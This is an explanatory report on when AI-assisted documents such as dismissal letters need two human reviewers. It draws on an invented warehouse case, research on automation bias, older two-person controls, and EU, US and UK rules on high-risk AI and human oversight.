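# Dual-approval review of high-risk AI-assisted content

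## What dual approval is and why one reviewer may not be enough

Dual approval means that an organisation may not issue a document until two qualified people have each checked and approved it. Banks have long used similar rules for payments, and armed forces for work on nuclear weapons. More recently, organisations have applied dual approval to AI-assisted content, meaning a document, message, record or recommendation that an AI system drafted, summarised or materially shaped, and that people will act on. The case for the rule is strongest for high-risk content, such as a dismissal letter, where an undetected error could seriously harm someone's safety, employment or legal standing.

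A warehouse company dismisses staff for lateness once they have three live written warnings within twelve months. A stock clerk received warnings in February, May and August, but an appeal panel withdrew the August warning in September, leaving two. In November the clerk was late again. The manager held a disciplinary hearing, loaded the clerk's personnel folder into an AI assistant and asked for a summary of the record. The manager then decided on dismissal and asked the assistant for a letter. Both the summary and the letter gave the number of warnings as three and left out an occupational health note linking several of the late mornings to hospital treatment.

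The manager is the first reviewer, the person who checks the AI's output first and often the one who asked for it. He reads the letter through, softens one sentence and approves it. The letter then goes to an adviser in human resources, the second reviewer, who checks the output after the first reviewer or in parallel. She sees the manager's approval at the top of her screen, confirms the notice period, the final pay and the paragraph on appeals, and approves the letter too. The company sends it that afternoon, though neither reviewer has opened the panel's September decision, a single page in the same folder.

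Employment lawyers already advise on letters of this kind. In *Generative AI and dismissal*, Rhodes and Hornsey (2026) explain how British employment tribunals apply the Burchell test to misconduct dismissals. Among other things, the employer must have genuinely believed that the employee was guilty and had reasonable grounds for that belief. An employer who relied on an AI summary that misstates evidence or drops context may struggle to show reasonable grounds. Rhodes and Hornsey advise the decision-maker to go through the evidence personally and reach a conclusion before using AI to draft the letter, but the warehouse manager did the reverse. The wrong count was in the summary before it was in the letter, so correcting only the letter would leave a decision based on a mistake.

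AI can also introduce a false statement while softening the tone. In *Do Not Use AI Alone to Break Layoff News*, a May 2026 article from SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, the attorney Mary Kathryn King gives the example of a draft with the stock reassurance that a layoff has nothing to do with performance, when it does. An employee who later sues can use that sentence against the employer. King is warning of a risk and does not report an actual case.

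An Australian case from 2025 partly resembles the invented letter. HRD's *Owner used ChatGPT to draft redundancy notice and blamed language barrier* recounts how the owner of a serviced apartment complex emailed a housekeeping supervisor, who had worked there for nearly five years, to say that her position would end in a month. The industry award that covered her job required him to consult her before deciding. He argued that he was not a native English speaker and had written the email with ChatGPT's help, and that the tool might have missed his meaning. The Commissioner rejected this because the owner had repeated in later messages and in evidence that the decision was made. The supervisor won one week's pay, A$1,162 before tax, plus superannuation.

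*Dismissed by ChatGPT* (Clifford, 2025) draws on the case to advise that employers must check AI-drafted letters for unintended meanings. The advice is sensible but fits these facts poorly. According to the Commissioner's findings, the email conveyed the owner's position accurately, and the fault lay in what he had failed to do before sending it. A second reader who only tidied the wording would have made the email more misleading. A useful second reader would have needed to know the award and be able to stop the owner from sending anything until he had talked to the supervisor.

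### Review, approval and audit

A qualified reviewer needs the knowledge to find the errors, access to the sources, time to check and authority to reject. The adviser in the warehouse case could count warnings and had the folder one click away. But if she had forty other letters to clear that day, she lacked the time to check that letter and so was not a qualified reviewer of it, whatever her job title.

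Review and approval are separate acts, though most office software combines them in a single button. Review means looking for errors, here by opening the folder and comparing each factual sentence of the letter with the record behind it. Approval means taking responsibility for issuing the letter. A person can do one without the other. A junior assistant may review the letter thoroughly but have no power to approve it, and the manager approved it after very little review. Dual approval, as defined above, requires both people to do both.

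An audit checks work after it has gone out. The company's head of human resources might select twenty dismissal letters each quarter and compare them with the files. An audit in January could well find the wrong count, but by then the clerk would have gone two months without wages.

In *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, the security engineer Ross Anderson offers a way to choose between checking before and checking after. Organisations can prevent a loss, detect it or recover from it, and if they are weak in one of these, they need to be stronger in another. Cashiers can easily take cash, so banks count it every day before the staff go home. Fraud is harder to detect with a letter of guarantee, in which one bank promises to cover a loan made by another, because the bank whose money is at risk is not the one watching the account and may learn of the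 fraud only when the borrower defaults. Anderson therefore focuses on prevention for guarantees, and does not want a single manager to be able to issue one. Much AI-assisted content is closer to the cash, since someone will notice a mistake and fix it easily, but a wrongful dismissal is closer to the guarantee, so prevention matters more.

### Three ways to arrange two reviewers

The manager and the adviser can sit down and review the letter together, with one reading out each statement and the other finding the page in the folder that supports it. They can answer each other's questions immediately, and each can see whether the other is really checking. The weakness is that one may defer to the other. If the manager says he knows the file well, for example, the adviser may stop checking.

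The reviewers can also work one after the other, with the first verdict visible to the second reviewer. The clerk's letter was reviewed this way. The process is easy to organise because a document passes from one queue to the next, and the second reviewer can see what the first one changed and need not repeat a settled argument. But she also learns, before she starts reading, that a colleague who knows the case better found nothing wrong.

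In blinded review, the second reviewer checks the draft without seeing the first reviewer's findings or verdict. The adviser would receive the original draft and the folder, and the company would compare her findings with the manager's only after both had finished. She cannot rely on his approval because she does not know whether he gave it. The company pays for a full second reading and needs a rule for disagreements. Blinding also doesn't protect against errors both reviewers get from the AI. If they start from the same faulty summary, they will both start with the three warnings it lists.

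### How two people can miss the same error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divide its effects into two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not point it out. For example, the manager never considers the hospital treatment because neither the summary nor the draft mentions it. A commission error is following a wrong automated output despite available information that contradicts it. For example, the manager approves the figure of three warnings even though the panel's decision in the folder contradicts it.

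A reviewer can catch the wrong count by looking up each claim in the letter. That method won't turn up the health note, because nothing in the letter leads to it. To find the note, someone has to start with the folder and look for what the letter omits.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error. Their main case studies cover Tesla's driver assistance, Airbus and Boeing cockpits, and two American missile-defence systems. These show that trained people over-rely on machines, but not how often this happens with office documents. Their closest example to paperwork is the UK Post Office scandal, which did not involve AI. Faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, and users kept trusting the system despite substantial evidence against it. Anderson, writing about the same scandal, points out that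 many legal systems presume accounting systems are working properly until someone produces evidence to the contrary. Adding reviewers who share that presumption does little good.

Adding a second reviewer may create two problems. One is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task because they share responsibility for it. For example, the manager may skim the letter because human resources will check it, while the adviser skims it because the manager was at the hearing. The other is correlated misses, in which both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so the second adds less. For example, both may check the letter against the AI's summary, find that it matches, and approve the wrong count.

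Correlated misses can happen even when both reviewers are conscientious. Two people with the same training and the same faulty summary can each spend half an hour on the letter and overlook the same page. Telling them to try harder would help with social loafing but not with this problem.

### Older two-person rules and what they were for

Organisations split responsibility between people long before computers existed. Anderson traces the practice to double-entry bookkeeping, which appears in the records of Jewish merchants in twelfth-century Cairo and let firms hire managers from outside the owner's family. Firms recorded each transaction in two books, as a credit in one and a debit in the other. All but the smallest had different clerks keep the two books, so a thief usually needed an accomplice. Banks call this principle dual control and back it up with audits, some unannounced.

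Dual control in the strict sense means that two people act together to authorise one transaction. Anderson distinguishes it from functional separation, in which people handle different parts of a process: one department orders the goods, a store clerk records their arrival, and an accounts clerk matches the invoice to both before anyone pays. He thinks functional separation is often the more important of the two against fraud, because it divides know-how as well as access. But if a manager is responsible for the facts in a dismissal letter and an adviser for the law, only the manager is expected to count the warnings, even though both sign.

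The four-eyes principle is the broadest version of dual approval. In ACT Wiki's *Four eyes*, the Association of Corporate Treasurers defines it as a rule that no employee should be able both to commit and to conceal fraud or errors in ordinary work, and applies it to both accidental and intentional acts. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* adds that the second person must be "independent and competent". Banking law applies the idea to management. After a series of bank failures, Germany tightened its banking act in the 1970s to require at least two managing directors for a bank licence. Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) likewise requires that at least two persons effectively direct a bank before it is authorised. These rules keep one person from running a bank alone, but they do not require a second person to review any particular document.

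Maker-checker rules apply to the individual item. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk manager at Citi, describes a "maker" who creates a payment request and a "checker" who examines and approves it. She justifies the check first by honest mistakes, which she expects everyone to make eventually, and then by suspicious payments. The procedure for the clerk's letter is similar, except that an AI system did much of the maker's work and the manager was already a kind of checker.

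The two-person rule comes from nuclear weapons, where it mainly guards against sabotage or unauthorised use. The U.S. Department of Energy's one-sentence definition, *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, bars anyone from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive while alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) covers the "incorrect act" as well as the unauthorised one. Both team members must know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect a wrong step promptly, and act at once to stop it. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team. This is a stricter standard for a qualified reviewer than most offices have, and it depends on the pair working together, usually within sight of each other, on a physical task where a wrong move is visible.

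The older rules therefore had mixed aims, and it matters which aim shaped a given procedure. A control against fraud works mainly by making a wrongdoer recruit an accomplice. The second person need not be very observant, because needing an honest colleague's signature is already an obstacle for a thief. An honest error needs no accomplice, so this obstacle doesn't prevent it. The manager is hiding nothing from the adviser and would be glad if she found the mistake, but she will find it only if she looks in the right place and knows enough to recognise it. Honesty is most of what a fraud control requires of her, but it doesn't help the clerk if she misses the mistake.

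Anderson makes a similar point about the Clark-Wilson model, a formal account of bookkeeping security that a computer scientist and an accountant published in 1987. Software built on the model can keep the books in balance, enforce the separation of duties and hold a transaction until a second manager signs, but it still "doesn't stop you paying cash into the wrong bank account". Because consistent records can still describe a wrong payment, someone has to compare them with outside evidence, and even professional checkers neglect this. Before the German payments firm Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €2.1 billion of its claimed assets missing, its auditors had gone three years without confirming balances with the banks, and had accepted screenshots from the company instead. A reviewer who checks an AI-drafted letter only against an AI-written summary similarly fails to check it against an independent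 source.

Newer frauds have also shown that the two checks in dual approval can fail together. Criminals who want to get a payment past two clerks can infect both clerks' computers, which Anderson considers easier than corrupting two people, especially if the firm sets up all its machines alike. An AI tool that gives both reviewers their picture of the facts can cause the same problem even when no criminal is involved.

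It is still unclear whether the warehouse company should want a second reviewer. The usual argument for one is that people overlook different things. The adviser may open the appeal decision when the manager did not, and a little extra reading then saves the clerk's job. The argument against is that people work differently when they know someone else is checking. If the manager and the adviser each read less closely because they rely on the other, the company pays for two reviews and could end up with a worse check than one person would have made alone. Researchers can measure how much less effort each reviewer makes and how much their misses overlap, and psychologists have done so with pairs of people supervising faulty automation.

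## How high-risk content is defined

A company that wants two qualified people to approve its riskiest documents must first decide which documents those are. It can start with the definitions that legislators in Europe and the United States use to separate risky uses of AI from ordinary ones. Most of these definitions classify software or the decisions it feeds into, rather than the documents a reviewer has to assess.

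### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has two routes to high-risk status, both in Article 6. One covers AI built into products, such as a safety component of a lift, where EU product law already requires a third party to assess the product. The other covers stand-alone systems whose provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, intends them for a use listed in Annex III. The annex has eight areas:

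- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment
- essential private and public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its use is specifically named under that area. Under employment, the annex names recruitment and selection, decisions on the terms of work, promotion and termination, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers. Software that matches staff to free desks is not one of these uses. High-risk systems remain legal, but their providers and the organisations that use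 them have extra duties, including human oversight under Article 14.

The Commission interprets the named uses by their effect. One of its examples is a tutoring platform that scores its self-employed teachers on ratings, punctuality and completed lessons. If a teacher's score stays below four out of five for three weeks, the system suspends the account for a month, and if the ratings don't recover, it closes the account permanently. The Commission counts this as termination, even though the platform never employed the teacher or sent a dismissal letter.

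Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from the high-risk list. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and it treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. A tool that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the ranking is still a main input to their decision.

The same reasoning should apply to documents. A risk rating describes the harm an error would do if it got through, and review lowers the chance that it gets through. If a company rated its dismissal letters as low-risk because two people check them, it could then drop the second check on the grounds that the letters are low-risk.

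### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A provider can still exempt a system with a listed use if the system meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a standard format. It may improve work a person has already finished. It may detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, as long as it doesn't replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

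A system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exception. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of someone, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. The provider assesses its own system, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider's assessment, and they can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

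Two of the European Commission's examples come close to the warehouse case. In one, a consultancy's managers decide on promotions, write their justifications and assign ratings before an AI assistant tidies the language. This system is exempt because it doesn't change any outcome or create new content. In the other, a manufacturer's system gathers attendance records that employees entered themselves and sends managers a monthly report. It is also exempt as long as it doesn't score or flag anyone or recommend anything.

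The assistant did more in the warehouse summary than in the attendance report. To count the warnings still in force, it had to work out which ones had expired or been withdrawn, and it got this wrong. It also left out the occupational health note. The Commission does not accept sorting material into "useful" and "less useful" as a narrow procedural task, because the sorting can influence the assessment that follows. A summary sorts material in much the same way, but its reader doesn't see what was left out.

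The promotion example fits Rhodes and Hornsey's advice to decide first and draft afterwards. An assistant has little chance to alter the decision if it polishes reasons the manager has already worked out, but it can change the decision unnoticed if it summarises the evidence beforehand.

### Draft guidelines and postponed dates

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the May draft appears to be the latest version. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

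The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in products. Its preamble gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Most of the standards are still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that a single harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

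Systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt from the duties until their designs change significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For at least another year, then, a European employer that wants a second reviewer for AI-assisted dismissal letters cannot rely on the AI Act's high-risk rules to decide which letters need one.

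### Does the Act reach the dismissal letter?

Suppose the warehouse is in Rotterdam, the duties already apply and the manager used a general-purpose chatbot. Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends first on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

Many chatbot providers present their product as suitable for almost anything. The European Commission would treat such a system as intended for high-risk uses too, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable, unless the provider consistently rules them out. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing shows managers using the chatbot to assess staff. On this reading, many general chatbots would be high-risk even when used only for a low-risk task, such as planning a canteen menu.

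High-risk status also depends on whether the manager used the chatbot to make a decision. The Commission includes cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output. The manager relied on the summary, which nobody outside the company would have seen, for the number of warnings. He asked for the letter after he had decided, so drafting it was arguably not part of making the decision. It doesn't fit the exception for improving finished work very well, though, since he gave the chatbot no draft to improve. The case for high-risk status therefore rests mainly on the summary.

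If the provider had clearly and consistently excluded employment decisions, the chatbot would not be high-risk on the provider's side. The employer might then take on the provider's duties under Article 25, which applies to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It is unclear whether a single request from one manager changes the intended purpose in this way. The case would be much clearer if the employer had configured the chatbot as its standard dismissal tool. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

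Two managers could therefore send the same wrong letter, drafted by equally capable chatbots, and only one would have used a high-risk system, because the providers described the chatbots differently in their sales material. This makes some sense for a law that regulates products, because a provider has to know its duties before it sells anything and cannot inspect every letter its customers write. But it doesn't help the human resources adviser decide how closely to read a particular letter.

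### American definitions

American rules come closer to classifying individual documents because they define risk by the role an AI system's output plays in a particular decision. They differ on who must comply and how much a human decision-maker's involvement affects whether a use counts as high-risk.

The U.S. Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs federal agencies' own use of AI. It defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The memorandum does not cover a private warehouse, but if the clerk worked at a federal depot, the summary would very probably qualify, because the dismissal rested on its count. The letter is less certain to qualify, because the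 manager had already decided. The memorandum can also cover documents that the EU's list omits, such as a medication leaflet in a federal hospital, which could be the principal basis for what a patient takes.

Colorado's 2024 act regulated high-risk systems, an approach similar to Europe's. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer. The National Law Review describes material influence as a meaningful role in the decision, so a company can't avoid the law simply by having a manager sign off. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

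The Denver version of the clerk's case is hard to settle until Colorado's attorney general issues detailed rules, which are due before the state's AI law takes effect. The Particle.news digest *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* lists employment among the areas the law covers. A second Particle.news digest, *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With Decision-Focused Framework*, describes the regulated tools as ones that turn personal data into outputs such as predictions, scores, recommendations, ranks or classifications. A bare summary of a personnel folder does not appear to be any of these, but a summary that states "three live warnings" is close to a recommendation when three is the threshold for dismissal.

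Where the Colorado law applies, much of its protection comes after the decision. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, people who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. EPIC also notes that many industries likely to use these tools are exempt and that individuals can't sue. Correction would suit the clerk's case, since one page from September disproves the count, but he would already have lost his job by then.

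In California, whether a system is covered depends much more on the human reviewer. Under California Privacy Protection Agency regulations that became final in September 2025, businesses that use automated technology for "significant decisions", such as hiring and termination, must meet new duties from 1 January 2027. But the rules cover only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They treat a person as genuinely involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

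That is close to the description of a qualified reviewer in the previous section, apart from the time to check. The Sacramento version of the case would therefore depend on what the manager did. He held the hearing and could have decided either way, which counts in the company's favour. But he took the number of warnings from the summary without opening the appeal decision. The worse his review was, the stronger the case that the regulations apply to the summary. A company could respond by improving its reviewers' work, or by only improving how it describes that work on paper.

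The European and Californian approaches conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different purposes. California's rule determines when the law should intervene, and it can reasonably leave a company alone if a competent person has really made the decision. But a company choosing which documents need a second reviewer cannot assume that the first reviewer did the job well. The European rule is safer for that choice because it rates the risk of a use before taking any human review into account.

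### A test for the document itself

A company can rate documents directly by asking what would happen if a particular document contained an error that nobody had caught. The test below is a synthesis of the concerns behind these laws and of Ross Anderson's distinction between losses that are easy to detect and repair and those that call for prevention. No regulator prescribes it, and no study has tested whether it selects the right documents. It has five criteria:

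- Severity: what is the worst that a plausible error could do to one person? Serious harm means injury, loss of a job or livelihood, or loss of liberty or an important legal right.
- Reversibility: could the organisation put the person back where they were, quickly and without lasting loss?
- Number affected: how many people will act on the same text, or have someone act on it against them?
- Chance of notice: would somebody other than the reviewers probably spot the error before it did harm?
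- Contestability: will the affected person see the content, understand what it rests on, and have a way to challenge it in time?

A document is high-risk if an error could seriously harm even one person and at least one of the following is true: the harm would be hard to reverse, the error would probably go unnoticed until it caused harm, or the person could not contest it in time. A document that could do only moderate harm can also be high-risk if it affects enough people. A document is never excluded because it affects few people, since that would exclude almost every letter to a single employee.

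Severity has to act as a threshold, because adding up scores for the five criteria can give a severe case and a trivial one the same total. Suppose each criterion is worth up to two points, with more points for more risk. The clerk's letter might get two for severity, one for reversibility, none for the number affected, two for the low chance of notice and one for contestability, for a total of six. An email to all staff with the wrong canteen hours might also total six, with none for severity, one for reversibility, two for the number affected, two for notice and one for contestability.

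The ratings for six common documents depend on the setting, but typical versions come out like this:

| Document | Worst plausible harm | Reversible? | People affected | Noticed before harm? | Contestable in time? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication leaflet | Injury or death | No | Every patient who gets it | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| Machine safety procedure | Injury or death | No | Everyone who works on the machine | Sometimes | Partly | Yes |
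| Candidate ranking | Loss of a fair chance at a job | Until someone else is hired | Every applicant | Unlikely | Rarely | Yes |
| Dismissal letter | Loss of a job | Partly | One | Unlikely | Partly | Yes |
| Court filing | Loss of a claim or defence | Sometimes | Usually a few | Depends on the error | Partly | Usually |
| Internal meeting summary | Confusion and extra work | Yes | The team | Likely | Yes | Not by default |

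The medication leaflet is the clearest case because most patients told to take a weekly tablet every day would have no reason to doubt the instruction, and they can't contest a mistake they don't know about. A pharmacist might catch it, but leaflets are partly meant for times when no pharmacist is available. Even so, Annex III does not list drafting leaflets. Its healthcare entries cover matters such as eligibility for services, health insurance pricing and emergency triage.

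A machine safety procedure can fail by leaving something out. For example, an AI draft might tell maintenance staff to switch off the main supply to a press before reaching inside, but not mention the separate hydraulic line. An experienced fitter may know about the line, but a new one won't, and new staff depend on the procedure most. The harm is only partly contestable, because workers can question the procedure only if they suspect a problem.

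A chatbot in the maintenance office is also unlikely to be a safety component under the AI Act, because it isn't part of the press. The European Parliament and Council now define a safety component as a component of a product or AI system that prevents or mitigates risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. The 2026 regulation also moves AI in machinery largely under separate machinery rules, with the new AI requirements due to apply by 2 August 2028, but these rules also concern what is in the machine.

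Candidate rankings are the clearest case of content that counts as high-risk under both the legal list and the test, although their severity takes some thought to judge. An applicant wrongly ranked fortieth loses what may have been only a small chance at a job. But employers often use the same tool for many vacancies. If a flaw deprives fifty strong applicants of a one-in-ten chance each, about five of them miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got. They are unlikely to find out, because rejected applicants rarely see the ranking. The European Commission includes ranking tools on the list but would exempt a tool that only converts CVs into a common format.

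The dismissal letter is easier to contest than the ranking. The clerk knows that the appeal panel withdrew the August warning and can point to the mistake within minutes. But he sees the letter only after he has lost his job, and an appeal may take weeks. The company could make the decision easier to contest by sending him the list of warnings before the manager decides and asking whether it is right. This would cost less than a second reviewer and would probably work better for this error, because the clerk has a strong reason to check and remembers the appeal. It would help less with the health note if he didn't realise that it mattered.

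Most court filings on the substance of a case belong in the high-risk class because the other side can't be relied on to point out every serious error. It has good reason to check whether a cited case exists and tell the judge if it doesn't, but no reason to mention that the filing left out the client's best argument. A request to move a hearing by a day is usually not high-risk. Annex III of the EU AI Act bases the classification on who uses the tool. In the European Commission's reading, a system that drafts judgments for a court is high-risk, but one that helps lawyers prepare their submissions is not, because the lawyers are not acting on the court's behalf.

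An internal summary of a routine meeting is low-risk as long as people use it only as a summary. If it gives the wrong date for the next meeting, someone who attended will probably correct it. The rating changes if the meeting was a disciplinary hearing, or if a manager later puts the summary in a personnel folder as evidence. A company therefore has to apply the test to how people use a document, and again when that use changes.

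When several AI components together influence a decision about a person, the European Commission assesses them as one system under the AI Act, so that a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. An employer could treat documents the same way. If a letter needs two approvals, the summary behind it should too, or both reviewers should at least check the letter against the original records.

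### When the class is too wide or too narrow

If a company sends everything to two reviewers, each item gets less attention, because reviewers have a fixed number of hours. Suppose the human resources adviser can spend six hours a day reading, and twelve dismissal letters arrive. She has half an hour for each, enough to open the employee's folder and count the warnings. Then the company extends dual approval to every AI-assisted message that names an employee, which adds 120 items a day. If she splits her time evenly, she has less than three minutes per item. The rule now covers eleven times as many documents, but each dismissal letter gets a worse check than before.

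If a reviewer refuses to hurry, a queue forms. Delay is harmful when the document is an urgent safety notice, and staff who wait days for routine approvals will look for ways around the process. For example, they may stop labelling text as AI-assisted. A narrower definition of high-risk content would better protect the documents that need careful review, but how narrow it should be also depends on the resources each review takes and how many errors it catches.

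Legislators have mostly worried that a wide high-risk class would burden business. Colorado's replacement law is narrower than the 2024 act. The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component because they thought the old one could make too many systems high-risk. The European Commission likewise excludes everyday management, such as allocating office space or setting lunch times within a shift, from the rules on terms of work. These are reasonable limits on regulation, but they are based on judgments about compliance costs and significance, so they don't show how many documents a reviewer can check properly.

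A high-risk class that is too narrow is harder to notice because the documents it misses never reach the second reviewer. For example, the European Commission accepts that court transcripts produced by speech-to-text software may become part of the record and that inaccuracies may affect fundamental rights. It still places plain transcription outside the high-risk class because the software is meant to record speech and does not interpret facts or law for the judge. But if a transcript drops the word "not" from a witness's answer, the judge may rely on the opposite of what the witness said. Under the content-level test, the transcript of a contested hearing would qualify as high-risk, at least for the passages that matter to the outcome.

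Police reports may fall into a similar gap. The law-enforcement uses in Annex III cover assessing someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim, using polygraphs and similar tools, evaluating the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during investigations. Turning an officer's recording into a written report doesn't clearly fit any of these. Yet an error in the report could contribute to an arrest or a charge, and the suspect may not see the text until much later.

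The EU can add such uses, but slowly, because the Commission reviews the list once a year and can amend it only under set conditions. A company can act faster by naming the documents that always need two approvals, such as dismissal letters and dosing instructions, and using the five criteria for anything unfamiliar. The person who wants to send a document should not be the only one who judges its risk, since the warehouse manager, for example, would probably have called his summary an internal note.

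## Rules that require a second person and rules that hold one person responsible

Once the warehouse company decides that dismissal letters are high-risk, it must decide how many people have to check each one. Safety regulators often require a second person to inspect work before anyone relies on it. Courts and legal regulators usually hold one person responsible for a document, however many people helped write it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system but requires two people for only one kind.

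### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The first three paragraphs of Article 14, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the organisation using it (the deployer) to carry out. For example, a provider of personnel software could link each sentence of a summary to its source page, or instruct employers to have someone open the folder.

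Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- (b) remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) interrupt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

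A provider could arguably satisfy point (b) by putting a warning above every summary that AI makes mistakes and that users tend to trust it too much. The warehouse manager could read that warning every morning, agree with it, and still not open the appeal panel's decision. The paragraph doesn't require anyone to show that awareness makes people check more.

Point (d) would not have helped the clerk either, because the power to override is useful only after someone has noticed the error. The manager could have changed "three warnings" to "two" at any time, but he believed there were three. Point (a) might have helped more if the provider had told users that the system often misses withdrawn warnings, because the manager would then have known what to look for.

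Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people support. The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the same three qualities. Neither passage requires more than one overseer.

It is also unclear how an inspector would check whether oversight works. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well the oversight works. The warehouse might well pass a checklist, since it has a trained manager, a warning notice and a way to edit the letter. Experimenters could give managers folders containing known mistakes and count how many they find. A two-signature rule has the same problem, since signatures are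 much easier to count than missed errors.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) is the Act's nearest equivalent to dual approval. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A football stadium using such a system to look for banned supporters, for example, would need two trained staff to confirm a match before turning anyone away.

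The preamble gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason for the extra check. The task also suits review by two people unusually well, because each can compare the same two images and reach a verdict in about a minute, without reading a long file or relying on a summary.

The rule could allow a weak second check. According to the preamble, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications. The Act does not expressly require blinded review, so a stadium could argue that the second employee had "separately" verified a match even if she saw her colleague's answer first.

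The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large because it covers the public bodies most likely to use the technology. In a country that uses the exception, a wrongly matched murder suspect could get one human check while a wrongly matched football supporter gets two. Governments can reasonably object that a lone officer at a remote border post may have no colleague to ask, but that better justifies an exception for urgent cases than an exemption for whole services.

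The two-person rule in Article 14(5) does not cover the hiring and dismissal software in Annex III, so a Dutch employer would be free to rely on one competent overseer.

### Meaningful involvement by one person

Data protection law is concerned with whether a person took part in the decision at all. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

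Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve" on every output. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, which the warehouse manager did not do.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A lawyer for the clerk in Rotterdam could argue that the AI's count of warnings was also an automated decision. That argument might succeed, but the manager held a hearing, and a line in a summary is further from a decision than a score that a lender routinely follows.

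In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the domestic GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The new articles loosen the restrictions on solely automated decisions, except those that use sensitive data such as health records. When a solely automated decision is significant, organisations must tell the people affected about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

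California's three conditions for human involvement, given in the previous section, are close to the European guidelines. A business whose technology replaces human decision-making must generally let people opt out. One way to avoid offering an opt-out is to let people appeal to a human reviewer who meets much the same conditions.

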